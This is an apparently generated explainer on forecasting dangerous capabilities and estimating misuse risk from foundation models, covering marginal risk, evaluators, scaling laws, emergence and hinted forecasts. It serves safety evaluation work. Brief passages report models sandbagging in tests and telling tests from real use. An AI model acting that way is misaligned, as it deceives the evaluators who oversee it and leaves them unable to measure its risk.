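# Predicting dangerous capabilities and measuring misuse risk from foundation models

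## What misuse risk is and what an estimate of it requires

A foundation model is an AI model, trained on broad data, that people can apply to many tasks. The language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are foundation models, as are many image and video generators. A model that finds security holes for a software owner can find the same holes for an intruder. Developers and governments therefore try to work out how much deliberate harm a new model would make possible and how well they need to protect it. This work begins with forecasts before the model exists and leads to a decision about whether to release it and on what terms.

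### Capability and risk

Much of the vocabulary comes from the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines for developers that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) numbers AI 800-1. The draft took its definition of a dual-use foundation model from a 2023 executive order, since revoked. Such a model performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples include helping non-experts to obtain chemical or biological weapons and enabling powerful cyberattacks. A model with such abilities meets the definition even if its safeguards make it refuse every dangerous request. The order also set a minimum size of tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). This threshold is crude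 because it excludes image generators small enough to run on a phone, which can still do serious harm.

A model's capability is what it can do when a competent user tries to get its best performance. One casual question does not reveal that. Evaluators rewrite prompts, connect the model to software tools and sometimes train it further, because a determined criminal could do the same. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes capability from propensity, a system's tendency to use what it can do. In misuse, a human supplies the intention, so capability matters more than propensity.

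Misuse risk is the probability that someone deliberately uses a model to cause harm, combined with the size of that harm. A common fraud that costs each victim a little can therefore be a large risk, and so can a very unlikely epidemic. Many decisions depend on a narrower quantity, marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond the risk people already pose with other tools.

A chatbot that could correctly answer any question from a public encyclopedia, including questions about dangerous germs, would be highly capable but add little risk, because anyone can already read the encyclopedia. An image generator that runs on a phone would fail almost any general test of ability, but suppose someone adjusts it to produce sexual pictures of a particular classmate and shares the adjusted model. People with no skill can then make pictures that used to take patience and Photoshop. *On the Societal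 Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) draws the same contrast between information that is already public and image models tuned to real people.

Assessments of marginal risk can become outdated as new evidence appears. The same paper examined seven earlier studies of misuse and judged six of them incomplete as evidence of added risk from open models, meaning models that anyone can download. Its preliminary analysis found that the added risk from automated searches for software vulnerabilities was low. More recently, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which one AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities the organisers had planted. It also reports that criminal groups and state-linked attackers now use AI in their operations.

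The choice of baseline also matters. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in marginal risk can add up. If developers compare each new model only with the previous one, every release can seem to add little risk while the total keeps rising.

### What evaluators test for, and who they are

Testing concentrates on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and abusive synthetic imagery (sexual images of children, or of real people who did not consent). Far more of the test evidence concerns weapons and cyberattacks, although the harm from imagery is already clear. In a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, cited by Bengio and colleagues, 2.2% said that someone had made intimate images of them without their consent. Models are already known to be capable of producing such images, so the open questions are how often this happens and how to stop it. Surveys and incident reports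 are more useful for answering these questions than model tests, and realistic tests would also require producing the abusive images.

For biological weapons, by contrast, the possible harm is enormous and there are few past events to count, so most of the evidence has to come from tests and expert judgment. This evidence already affects releases. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out, from their tests, that the models would meaningfully help novices. Cyberattacks are suited to testing because a model can work inside an isolated computer environment where software automatically checks whether it has broken in. Government priorities also favor work on biological and cyber risks. The US institute responsible for testing concentrates, in NIST's description, on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and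 the 2025 draft guidelines had appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse but none on imagery.

Developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI know most about a model's design and control how other people first get access to it. Government institutes run their own tests and bring in knowledge of threats that companies lack. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The US institute began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, according to NIST. Outside evaluators check developers' work or supply tests. For example, the company Scale AI supplied DualChem, a benchmark of chemistry risk, in October 2026, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)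 describes.

### From training plans to harm

Nobody can observe the misuse risk of a model that does not exist yet, and even for a finished model most of the harm lies in the future. An estimate therefore depends on a series of inferences, each with its own kind of error. A developer first forecasts the model's capabilities from its training plans. Once the model is finished, tests replace that forecast with measured capabilities. Evaluators then use the measurements to infer how much the model would help a real actor, and how much harm that help would lead to, given safeguards and all the other barriers.

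The training plans set the amount of data, the number of parameters and the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. More of each usually gives a better model. The U.S. AI Safety Institute treats these quantities as useful rules of thumb with limited precision and an uncertain relationship to particular capabilities. Loss, a measure of a model's prediction errors, is the easiest quantity to extrapolate, but it is a poor guide to when an ability will appear. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes a pattern in which loss declines smoothly during training while an ability appears abruptly. Forecasts from training compute also leave out much of what makes the finished product capable. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from work after the initial training and from letting models compute for longer before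 they answer. A general-purpose model can also turn out to be good at something nobody thought to forecast.

Tests on the finished model can overstate or understate its capabilities. Scores are too high if the training data contained the test questions, or if a multiple-choice format lets the model reach right answers by shortcuts. They are too low if the evaluators fail to draw out the model's best performance. Outside groups reportedly used better supporting software to get greater cyber capabilities from some models than the pre-release tests had shown. Models have also scored below their real ability in experiments, a pattern that researchers call sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

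Even an accurate score goes out of date, because later tools and further training can make the same model more capable. Some developers keep a "safety buffer" to allow for these gains. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' published safety policies, gave one policy 25% for its buffer and asked for more detail about the enhancements and forecasts behind it. Without that detail, outsiders can hardly tell whether the buffer is wide enough.

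How much a model helps with misuse depends on who is using it and for what, so the model's test score alone is not enough to estimate the risk. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which a model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols, but they remain substantially uncertain about how much such abilities raise the risk. Evaluators have to guess at a malicious user's time, money and skill. Often they must also replace the dangerous task with a safe or simpler proxy task, and the results may not carry over even to tasks that look closely related. One AI system finished in the top 3% of the 2025 picoCTF, a high-school-level hacking contest, but solved nothing in the professional-level PlaidCTF. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that inexpensive early benchmarks may suggest a danger that more realistic tests do not confirm. Methods for measuring help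 directly are still under discussion. NIST is taking public comments until February 22, 2027 on draft practices for evaluating uplift, the improvement in a person's performance due to access to a model.

Even when a model helps an attacker, harm may not follow. An attack usually requires a series of tasks, and a model may make only a few of them easier. Someone still has to obtain materials, work with equipment and carry out the plan, and existing controls on materials may affect the outcome more than the model does. Safeguards on the model also reduce the harm, but it is hard to estimate by how much. Attackers find them harder to defeat than they used to, but still sometimes succeed. The estimate also requires facts about people, such as how many want to cause this kind of harm and how many of those have the means. Governments hold some of that information and keep part of it secret. There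 is no long record of the worst outcomes to check an estimate against, so estimating how much harm a model's help would lead to relies on judgment more than the other steps do.

Each estimate depends on the one before it, so an early error can affect the final result. Developers can allow for this by leaving a margin of safety between the risk they measure and the risk they accept. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests a larger margin for risks that are more severe or less certain. The chain of estimates works better for ruling out danger than for showing it. Evaluators can stop if a model fails at tasks much simpler than the dangerous one despite their serious effort to get its best performance, but if it succeeds, they still have to make all the remaining inferences.

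### Why forecast before training

A dangerous model is a security problem as soon as it exists. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the example of a model that can help design dangerous pathogens, which is a concern even before anyone can buy it. A thief who copied its weights (the trained model's parameter values) could remove the safeguards and run it where the developer couldn't monitor it. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers could put some defences in place fairly quickly, but securing buildings and hardware supply chains would likely take years. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advises that if managing misuse risk depends on keeping a model confidential, the developer should build it only after sufficiently reducing the risk of theft. To follow that advice, a developer needs some idea, before training, of how dangerous the model will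 be.

Work on tests also has to start early. Experts who can judge weapons-related answers are scarce, and much of the relevant information is closely guarded. Outside evaluators brought in at the end may have very little time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports pre-release access ranging from none to more than 20 business days. A few days may be enough to run an existing test, but designing a new one, fixing its faults and running it again takes longer.

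A developer can add a filter on users' requests shortly before release, but can only remove dangerous material from the training data before the model trains on it. For models with downloadable weights, removing this material is one of the more durable protections. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which it was ten times more effective than later defences at preventing people from retraining a model for harm, though the model may also lose some beneficial capabilities.

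Releasing a model's weights is irreversible because nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded. A developer that finds a problem in a model on its own servers, by contrast, can restrict access or go back to an earlier version. Hosting sites can take released weights down, which deters casual users, but a motivated person can still get a copy from someone who kept one. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that unexpected capabilities often come to light only after deployment. By then, a developer can no longer withdraw an open-weight model.

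A developer who acts on a forecast may spend months on defences against a capability that never appears, or filter out data that legitimate biologists would have wanted the model to learn from. Bengio and colleagues describe the general problem as an "evidence dilemma" in which early action may be ineffective or even harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. As a middle course, the U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends measuring capabilities more often during development and planning additional protection when an uncertain forecast includes a dangerous outcome. A rough forecast is enough to guide these steps if it comes early.

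## Predicting test scores from training compute

Before a large training run, a developer knows roughly how much compute the run will use and has usually trained much smaller models in a similar way. The developer can then forecast the large model's performance with a scaling law, a formula that relates performance to training compute, model size or the amount of data. The developer fits the formula to the small models' results and extrapolates to the large one. The most reliable scaling laws predict loss, but evaluators need test scores, which are harder to predict.

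### Laws for loss

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, and pretraining loss is the average over a large sample of text. The loss can't reach zero, because even a perfect model could not always predict a writer's next word with certainty.

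OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses a common form of the law, in which C is training compute and L is the loss at the end of training:

L(C) = aC^b + c

The constant c is the irreducible loss, which remains however much compute the developer uses. The other term is the avoidable loss. Its size depends on a, and it shrinks as compute grows, at a rate set by the negative number b. *Universal scaling law* (Bu, Han and colleagues, 2026) estimated b at −0.091 for one series of runs at Meta. At that value, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 19% of the remaining avoidable loss.

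Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. A small model trained on a lot of text can therefore use as much compute as a large model trained on little. To tell such cases apart, developers use a law with separate terms for the number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens, D:

L(N, D) = c + A/N^α + B/D^β

The term with N is the loss from the model being too small, and the term with D is the loss from too little data. A and B set the size of each term, while α and β set how quickly more parameters or more data reduce it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) derives a similar law from information theory, but in that version only the scarcer resource limits performance, so extra data does little for a model too small to use it.

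Loss forecasts can be very accurate. Bu and colleagues used models of 1.18 to 4.16 billion parameters to forecast the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model throughout its training to within 0.5%. This was a short step up in size, and the team kept tokens per parameter fixed and adjusted the training settings by a set rule. Bengio and colleagues report that predictable improvement has held across six orders of magnitude of model size. They add that scaling laws are patterns in past results and may fail at untried levels of compute or data.

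### Two routes from compute to a score

The two-stage route first forecasts the loss and then converts it into a test score. A common conversion is a logistic curve, which is S-shaped:

accuracy = f + h / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here f is the lowest score, such as the 25% expected from guessing on a test with four options per question, and h is the difference between f and the highest possible score. L₀ is the loss at which a model's score is halfway between the lowest and highest, and k sets how steep the curve is.

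L can be the loss on general text or a measure of the probability the model gives to the correct answers. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers of Llama 3 used answer probabilities. This works well for multiple-choice questions, but it is less clear what to measure when a model has to write a program.

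Loss on general text can be a poor guide to performance on a particular task. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 reasoning models by their loss on web text and compared the ranking with their scores on six hard tests. The average correlation was only 0.36, where 1 would mean the same order. The researchers then gave the models worked solutions to the test problems, written by stronger models, and measured how well each model predicted the next token in them. Ranking the models by these measurements raised the average correlation to 0.81. In a separate experiment, the same kind of measurement roughly halved the error in forecasting scores over an 18-fold increase in compute.

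The direct route leaves out the intermediate step and relates the score to compute. One version makes accuracy a logistic function of the logarithm of compute. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) attributes it to work by Owen in 2024. Krajewski and colleagues propose another curve:

−log Q = G / C^γ

Q is the share of questions the model answers correctly. G reflects how hard the test is for this family of models, and γ sets how quickly the models improve with compute. As C grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and Q approaches 100%. For multiple-choice tests, the researchers first subtract the effect of guessing, so a raw score of 40% on a four-option test becomes (40 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 20%.

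The 100% ceiling on scores is an assumption. Krajewski and colleagues offer a version with a lower ceiling for tests that contain mislabelled questions. Majumdar argues that some tasks have a lower ceiling for every model, because their questions leave out information needed to determine the right answer.

In the two-stage route, a small error in the predicted loss can become a large error in the predicted score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that accuracy rises by 10 percentage points whenever loss falls by 0.05. If the developer forecasts a loss of 2.00 and the actual loss is 2.02, the loss forecast is off by about 1%, but the predicted score is 4 percentage points too high.

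Krajewski and colleagues compared the two routes on their own models, in a project of 130 training runs with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted each law to the smaller runs and forecast scores on twelve tests for runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. The direct law was off by 1.5 percentage points on average, against 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-stage route. The direct law's errors ranged from half a point on a set of science questions to 5.6 points on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics.

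The two-stage route still has an advantage when models differ in size and training data. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, note that models with the same pretraining loss tend to get similar scores even if one is larger and the other was trained on more text. The route also helps a developer find the cause of a failed forecast. If the loss matched the forecast but the score did not, the error was in the conversion from loss to score.

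### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A model trained with 10^22 FLOPs answers 10% of a test's questions correctly, and guessing earns nothing. From a series of models, the developer estimates that accuracy is a logistic function of log compute with a slope of 1.2 per factor of ten:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −2.197 + 1.2 × (log₁₀ C − 22)

The constant −2.197 sets the accuracy to 10% at 10^22 FLOPs. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.2 to z, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 3.3. The odds rise from 0.11 (1 to 9) at 10^22 FLOPs to 0.37 at 10^23, an accuracy of 27%, and to 1.22 at 10^24, an accuracy of 55%.

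The developer has only estimated the slope, so it makes sense to try a lower and a higher one:

| Slope | 10^21 FLOPs | 10^22 FLOPs | 10^23 FLOPs | 10^24 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.3% | 10% | 21% | 40% |
| 1.2 | 3.2% | 10% | 27% | 55% |
| 1.5 | 2.4% | 10% | 33% | 69% |

At 10^21 FLOPs the three curves differ by about two percentage points, so a 100-question test could hardly show which slope is right. At 10^24 they differ by 29 points. If the developer's policy requires more protection once a model scores 50%, the model could reach that score anywhere between about 2.9 × 10^23 and 2.8 × 10^24 FLOPs, nearly a tenfold range. Even this range assumes that the curve is logistic.

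### How far ahead forecasts have held

The best-known advance forecasts are for GPT-4, released in 2023. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after the training run began, without looking at partial results, and the final loss matched the forecast closely.

OpenAI also used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems in HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. It used a law similar to the direct law above, in which the average negative logarithm of the pass rate falls as a power of compute. OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and registered its forecasts before training finished. The forecasts were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest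 group.

These forecasts left out the 15 hardest problems. OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once in many attempts, because very low pass rates are difficult or impossible to estimate. A dangerous capability that small models lack would be more like the problems OpenAI left out. The report also described a task called Hindsight Neglect, on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI said it planned to register forecasts for various capabilities before future large runs, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field.

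Researchers can check a law without waiting for a new model by backtesting it. They fit the law to small models, forecast the score of a larger one that already exists and compare the forecast with the real score. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, did this with Pythia, a public family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They used 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a set of competition problems. Their compute law adds a constant E to the direct law:

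−log(pass rate) = E + G / C^γ

On GSM8K, forecasts for the largest model became reliable once the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of its compute. The error then levelled off at about 10% of the negative logarithm of the pass rate. For a true pass rate of 10%, that error would put the forecast between about 8% and 13%. When the fit used only smaller models, the errors grew and the fitted values of E, G and γ became unstable.

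For a single attempt at each problem, the fitted E was about 2, which, taken literally, means that no amount of compute would raise the pass rate above about 14%. Yet OpenAI reported that GPT-4, which was trained on part of GSM8K's training set, scored 92% on GSM8K. A law fitted to one family of models can therefore be badly wrong for models that other developers train with different data and methods.

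### Tasks and data that break the trend

Even a short-range forecast can fail if scores follow no steady trend. Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly as loss fell, following a straight line after a simple transformation. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, were very noisy, showed no trend, or jumped suddenly after a flat stretch (known as emergence).

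Which models seemed better also depended on the validation data, the text on which researchers measure loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama, by their scores on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. At a given loss, the RedPajama models seemed to do better when they measured loss on text from C4, but the C4 models seemed to do better when they measured it on computer code. The models and their CoQA scores were the same in both comparisons.

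Trends also depended on how researchers ran the experiment. Two earlier studies shared ten tasks, and Lourie and colleagues show three on which the trends clearly differed. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean scaling law in the other. The studies differed in several details, including the number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study appeared to find no trend only because its models' losses were too similar for a trend to be visible.

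The 39% figure describes the shapes of curves, not forecasting error. Lourie and colleagues count a sudden S-shaped rise as irregular because it is hard to extrapolate, although a logistic law might fit it well once some models' scores have started to improve. They also expect that better methods may make more tasks predictable.

### Updating the forecast during training

A developer can revise a forecast once the large run is under way. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to make such forecasts, using data from 144 earlier training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. The network uses a new model's test scores from the first 20% of training, and the probabilities the model gives to individual tokens, to predict its scores for the rest of the run.

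On 66 tasks, the network's forecasts were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic laws. The logistic laws did not use the new run's early scores, but Hu and colleagues gave them the run's true future loss, which nobody would know in practice. About 90% of the network's improvement came from replacing the fixed formula with a flexible predictor that uses those early scores. The network also gives a range for each forecast, and ranges meant to contain 80% of results contained 77.6%.

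Many of these scores change little, so errors of 2 to 4 points are less impressive than they sound. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, always guessing the average score from earlier runs gave an error of 5.3 points. The logistic law reduced this to 3.2 and the network to 1.4. All the tasks are multiple choice, so the method may work differently when a model has to write its own answers.

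A forecast of this kind could warn a developer in time to improve security or prepare tests, but too late to influence the choice of training data.

### Why the results can all be true

The studies with the smallest errors used the tasks most favorable to prediction. OpenAI left out problems that its small models could not solve, and Krajewski and colleagues fitted their law only to scores at least 5 points above chance, while Lourie and colleagues included all 46 tasks from the earlier study regardless of their trends. The choice of problems may also explain why OpenAI could forecast across a factor of 1,000 in compute, while the Pythia backtests became unreliable beyond a factor of about 100. Schaeffer and colleagues drew their problems at random, so some were probably far too hard for small models.

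Forecast accuracy also depends on whether one team trained all the models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) notes that each family of models and each test has its own coefficients. Krajewski and colleagues used one training recipe throughout. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) backtested forecasts on 38 released models from a public leaderboard. Their forecasts directly from compute were typically off by about 12 points, compared with 2 or less for Krajewski and colleagues.

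Pimpale and colleagues also tried predicting scores from compute in two stages. The error was about 10 points when the intermediate step was a measure of general ability based on several tests, and about 20 when it was a rating based on users' preferences between chatbots. Predicting scores directly from compute is therefore not always better. When models come from many developers, a good intermediate measure can reduce the error, but a poor one can raise it by about two-thirds.

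A developer can forecast its own next model better than an outsider can, because it can train a series of small models the same way as the planned one. The forecast is most reliable if those small models already score clearly above chance and the planned run uses no more than about 100 times their compute.

### What training compute leaves out

Krajewski and colleagues fitted their law only to models straight from pretraining, and they warn that later training can change the scores. Most people use models that have had such training, for example reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success.

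Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tried to include this later work. They collected scores from thousands of models on six tests and estimated, for each level of pretraining compute, a score that only about 2% of models exceed. This estimate is more useful than an average for judging misuse, because a determined user would choose one of the best available versions of a model. For 10^24 FLOPs, it was 54% on difficult mathematics problems and 83% on an instruction-following test.

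Zhang and colleagues then checked whether curves fitted to earlier models still described models released in the following months. On four of the six tests, the share of new models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the expected share. In mathematics, the best scores at a given level of pretraining compute kept rising. Training after pretraining also raised scores much more in mathematics and instruction-following than on tests of knowledge. The check covered only levels of compute for which they already had data, so it shows how well the curves hold up over time but not whether they apply to larger models.

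Tools and supporting software can matter as much as training. Pimpale and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a simple set of tools, and it solved about 33% of the real software problems in SWE-bench Verified. The best public system using the same model solved 62%. A law based only on training compute would predict the same score for both.

Models can also use more compute when answering, by reasoning for longer or making more attempts. Krajewski and colleagues added the number of attempts to their law for HumanEval. They found that extra attempts helped more when the model had more training compute, and their forecasts were off by 2.8 percentage points on average. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. That measure suits computer intrusion better than laboratory work, because an intruder can often see at once whether an attempt has worked, while someone following bad laboratory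 advice may not find the mistake for weeks. Pimpale and colleagues did not account for newer models that reason at length before answering, and said their forecasts might be too low as a result.

### Forecasts for dangerous capabilities

None of these studies fitted a law relating training compute to a test of dangerous capability. They used tests of school science, mathematics, general knowledge, reasoning and programming. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) names anticipating dangerous capabilities as one purpose of better forecasts, but its experiments use mathematics and academic questions. In one case, a standard law's forecast fell 12 to 13 points short because the small models scored near zero.

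The closest published example seems to be a forecast by Pimpale and colleagues for Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills. They predicted that by January 2026 the best models would solve 55% of its tasks with simple tools and 66% with better ones. They based the forecast on models' release dates because developers no longer publish the training compute of most leading models. They had backtested the method on six general tests but not on Cybench.

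Developers know their own compute, so they could fit such a law privately. They would need to run the same test on a series of models, which is practical for automated hacking challenges but expensive when experts have to grade the answers. The smallest models might also score zero, which would make their results useless for estimating the trend. Developers could instead forecast scores on an ordinary test and assume that the dangerous capability will improve at the same pace. The results of Zhang and colleagues show how that assumption can fail. At a given level of compute, the best mathematics scores kept rising while the best scores on four other tests barely changed.

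## Predicting what small models and small samples do not show

On a hard task, every small model may score zero, which leaves no trend for a scaling law to extrapolate. Suppose one model would solve 0.1% of a certain kind of problem and a model with ten times the compute would solve 1%. On a 100-question test, there is about a one-in-three chance that both score zero. If they did, the developer could not tell this family of models from one that was making no progress.

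Models are especially likely to score zero on dangerous tasks, because many of these tasks take a long series of steps and one mistake can ruin the result. These are also the tasks on which an unexpected success would do the most harm. A similar problem arises with a finished model, when a test of a thousand requests finds no failures but users will send billions. In both cases, researchers look for a quantity that still varies when the plain score stays at zero.

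### The dispute over emergence

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and collects dozens of examples. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOPs, when their scores rose sharply. On another test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. Its developers suggested that the model's design might be at fault, but Google's PaLM later beat chance with a similar design and much more compute.

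Many of these jumps may come from the way researchers score the answers, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Suppose that an answer is n tokens long, that a model gets each token right with probability p, and that it earns a point only if every token is right. If the errors are independent, then

accuracy ≈ p^n

Accuracy on a ten-token answer is 0.1% when a model has a 50% chance of getting each token right, 11% when that chance is 80%, and 60% when it is 95%. Steady progress on single tokens therefore looks like a sudden leap in accuracy. A short test exaggerates the effect, since 100 questions are too few to detect an accuracy of 0.1%.

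"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored GPT-3's arithmetic answers by how many tokens were wrong, and the improvement with model size became smooth. When the paper added more test questions, even the smallest models beat chance under the original all-or-nothing scoring. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed jumps in ability appeared under two scores, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

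Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation themselves. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models gave steadily higher probabilities to the correct answers while their scores stayed near chance. They could not tell from these probabilities at what scale the scores would start to rise.

Some jumps remain even when researchers use a smoother score. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four, including GSM8K and the exam questions of MMLU, models stayed at chance until their pretraining loss fell to about 2.2. The turning point remained when the team rescored MMLU and a similar Chinese test by the probability the models gave to the correct answer. Other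 developers cannot use 2.2 as a warning level, because the figure depends on the team's training text and how they split it into tokens.

Chance may explain some sudden jumps in capability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times on the same addition task, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that learned to add longer numbers and a group that did not. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but a researcher who trained only one model of each size could see a sudden jump at whichever size a run happened to succeed. The two groups remained distinct when the team measured loss instead of accuracy.

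Zhao and colleagues found the same split in a real language model with half a billion parameters. They reset part of it in 80 different ways and trained each copy further on news text mixed with exam questions. Some copies stayed near 0% on MMLU, while others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. Copies of a model three times as large all scored around 25% or higher. Much of this difference came from learning to answer in the multiple-choice format, so it is weak evidence about knowledge. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters showed sudden, random jumps in capability during training, which occurred when a model learned which parts of the text to attend to for the task.

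A smoother score can reveal progress in models that would otherwise all score zero. But an attacker usually needs the whole task to work, so a developer forecasting misuse still has to predict the all-or-nothing result. Since a developer normally trains its largest model only once, it may be most honest to forecast a probability that the ability will appear.

### Hinted scaling laws

Van Adrichem and colleagues kept the all-or-nothing score and made the test easier by an adjustable amount, the hint level H. At H = 0 the test is unchanged. They tried three kinds of hint, including truncation and masking. In truncation, the prompt includes the first part of a worked solution, and H is the fraction shown. In masking, the prompt includes the whole solution with randomly chosen words hidden, and H is the fraction left visible. They removed the final answer from these solutions so that a model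 could not copy it.

Logit mixing uses a stronger model as a teacher. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every possible next token a numerical score, called a logit. The method adds H times the teacher's logits to the small model's logits, so a higher H gives the teacher more influence over the answer.

They tested these hints on Delphi, a series of models built to one recipe with between 3 × 10^18 and 10^23 FLOPs of training compute. Without hints, Delphi models stayed close to zero on GSM8K until about 10^22 FLOPs. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from 9 × 10^18 FLOPs upward scored above 7%. The small models now had scores that rose with compute, and the researchers could fit one law to compute and hint level together:

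accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B) / (1 + e^(−z))), where z = β₁ log₁₀ C + β₂ H + β₃

F is the floor at which scores stay until the ability appears. B and A are the bottom and top of an S-shaped curve. Under the law, compute and hints both raise z, so adding one unit of H has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(β₂/β₁). The researchers use the hinted scores to estimate how fast z grows with compute. To forecast a large model's score without hints, they enter its compute and set H to zero.

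A forecast that used logit mixing and only models with up to 10^20 FLOPs came within 3 percentage points of the 10^23-FLOP model's actual GSM8K score of 25.9%. The forecast from a standard law fitted to the same models' unaided scores was 13 points too low, and the forecast from one fitted to only the three smallest models was too high. Both errors arise because, when all the scores are near zero, tiny random differences between them determine the slope of the fitted curve, so the forecast can miss in either direction. In the worst case, a standard law fitted to two small Qwen2.5 models predicted almost 100% for a larger model that scored 12%. The hinted forecast from the same two models was off by 3 points.

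Predicting loss first and then converting it to accuracy did not solve the problem. Loss fell smoothly across the small Delphi models, but the researchers still had to fit the conversion using accuracy scores near zero, so the forecasts stayed close to zero at every scale.

Across Delphi and several families of released models, hinting reduced the median error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. Most of these families have no suitable outside teacher, so the researchers averaged the forecasts from truncation and masking. This average beat the standard law in 17 of 19 comparisons. On Delphi, long-range forecasts were well below the true score with masking alone and well above it with truncation alone, so the average was accurate partly because the errors cancelled.

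The logit-mixing forecasts were also sensitive to random seeds. They were off by 3.3 points on average when the team trained several models with different seeds at most levels of compute and averaged their scores, and by 10.2 points when it trained only one model per level.

The hint also has to distinguish between models that all score zero without it. As a check, the researchers gave models the correct answer some fraction of the time. Every model that had scored zero improved by the same amount, so the hinted scores added no information.

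These tests covered only mathematics and general knowledge, and a program or another model could check the answers. Truncation and masking both require a correct worked solution to every problem, and logit mixing requires a teacher that can do the task, whether or not it is given the solution. Writing full solutions to weapons-related tasks would create the material that developers want to keep away from people, so evaluators would probably have to use safer proxy tasks. Hacking challenges look more suitable because many practice challenges already have known solutions, and the researchers suggest that a hint for an AI agent could replay part of a successful attempt and let the model finish.

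### Fine-tuning smaller models

Evaluators can also help a small model by training it on the task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that this further training, called fine-tuning, makes an ability appear in weaker models, and that more training examples make it appear in weaker models still. They describe a model's score with a line that is flat and then bends upward:

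score = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score from guessing, and A sets how quickly the score rises after the bend. E is the loss at which the ability begins. Fine-tuning on D examples moves that point:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + m

The researchers fine-tune small models on different numbers of examples and fit k, α and m to the results. They then reduce D to the handful of examples a user might put in an ordinary prompt. E at that point is their forecast of when the ability will appear without fine-tuning.

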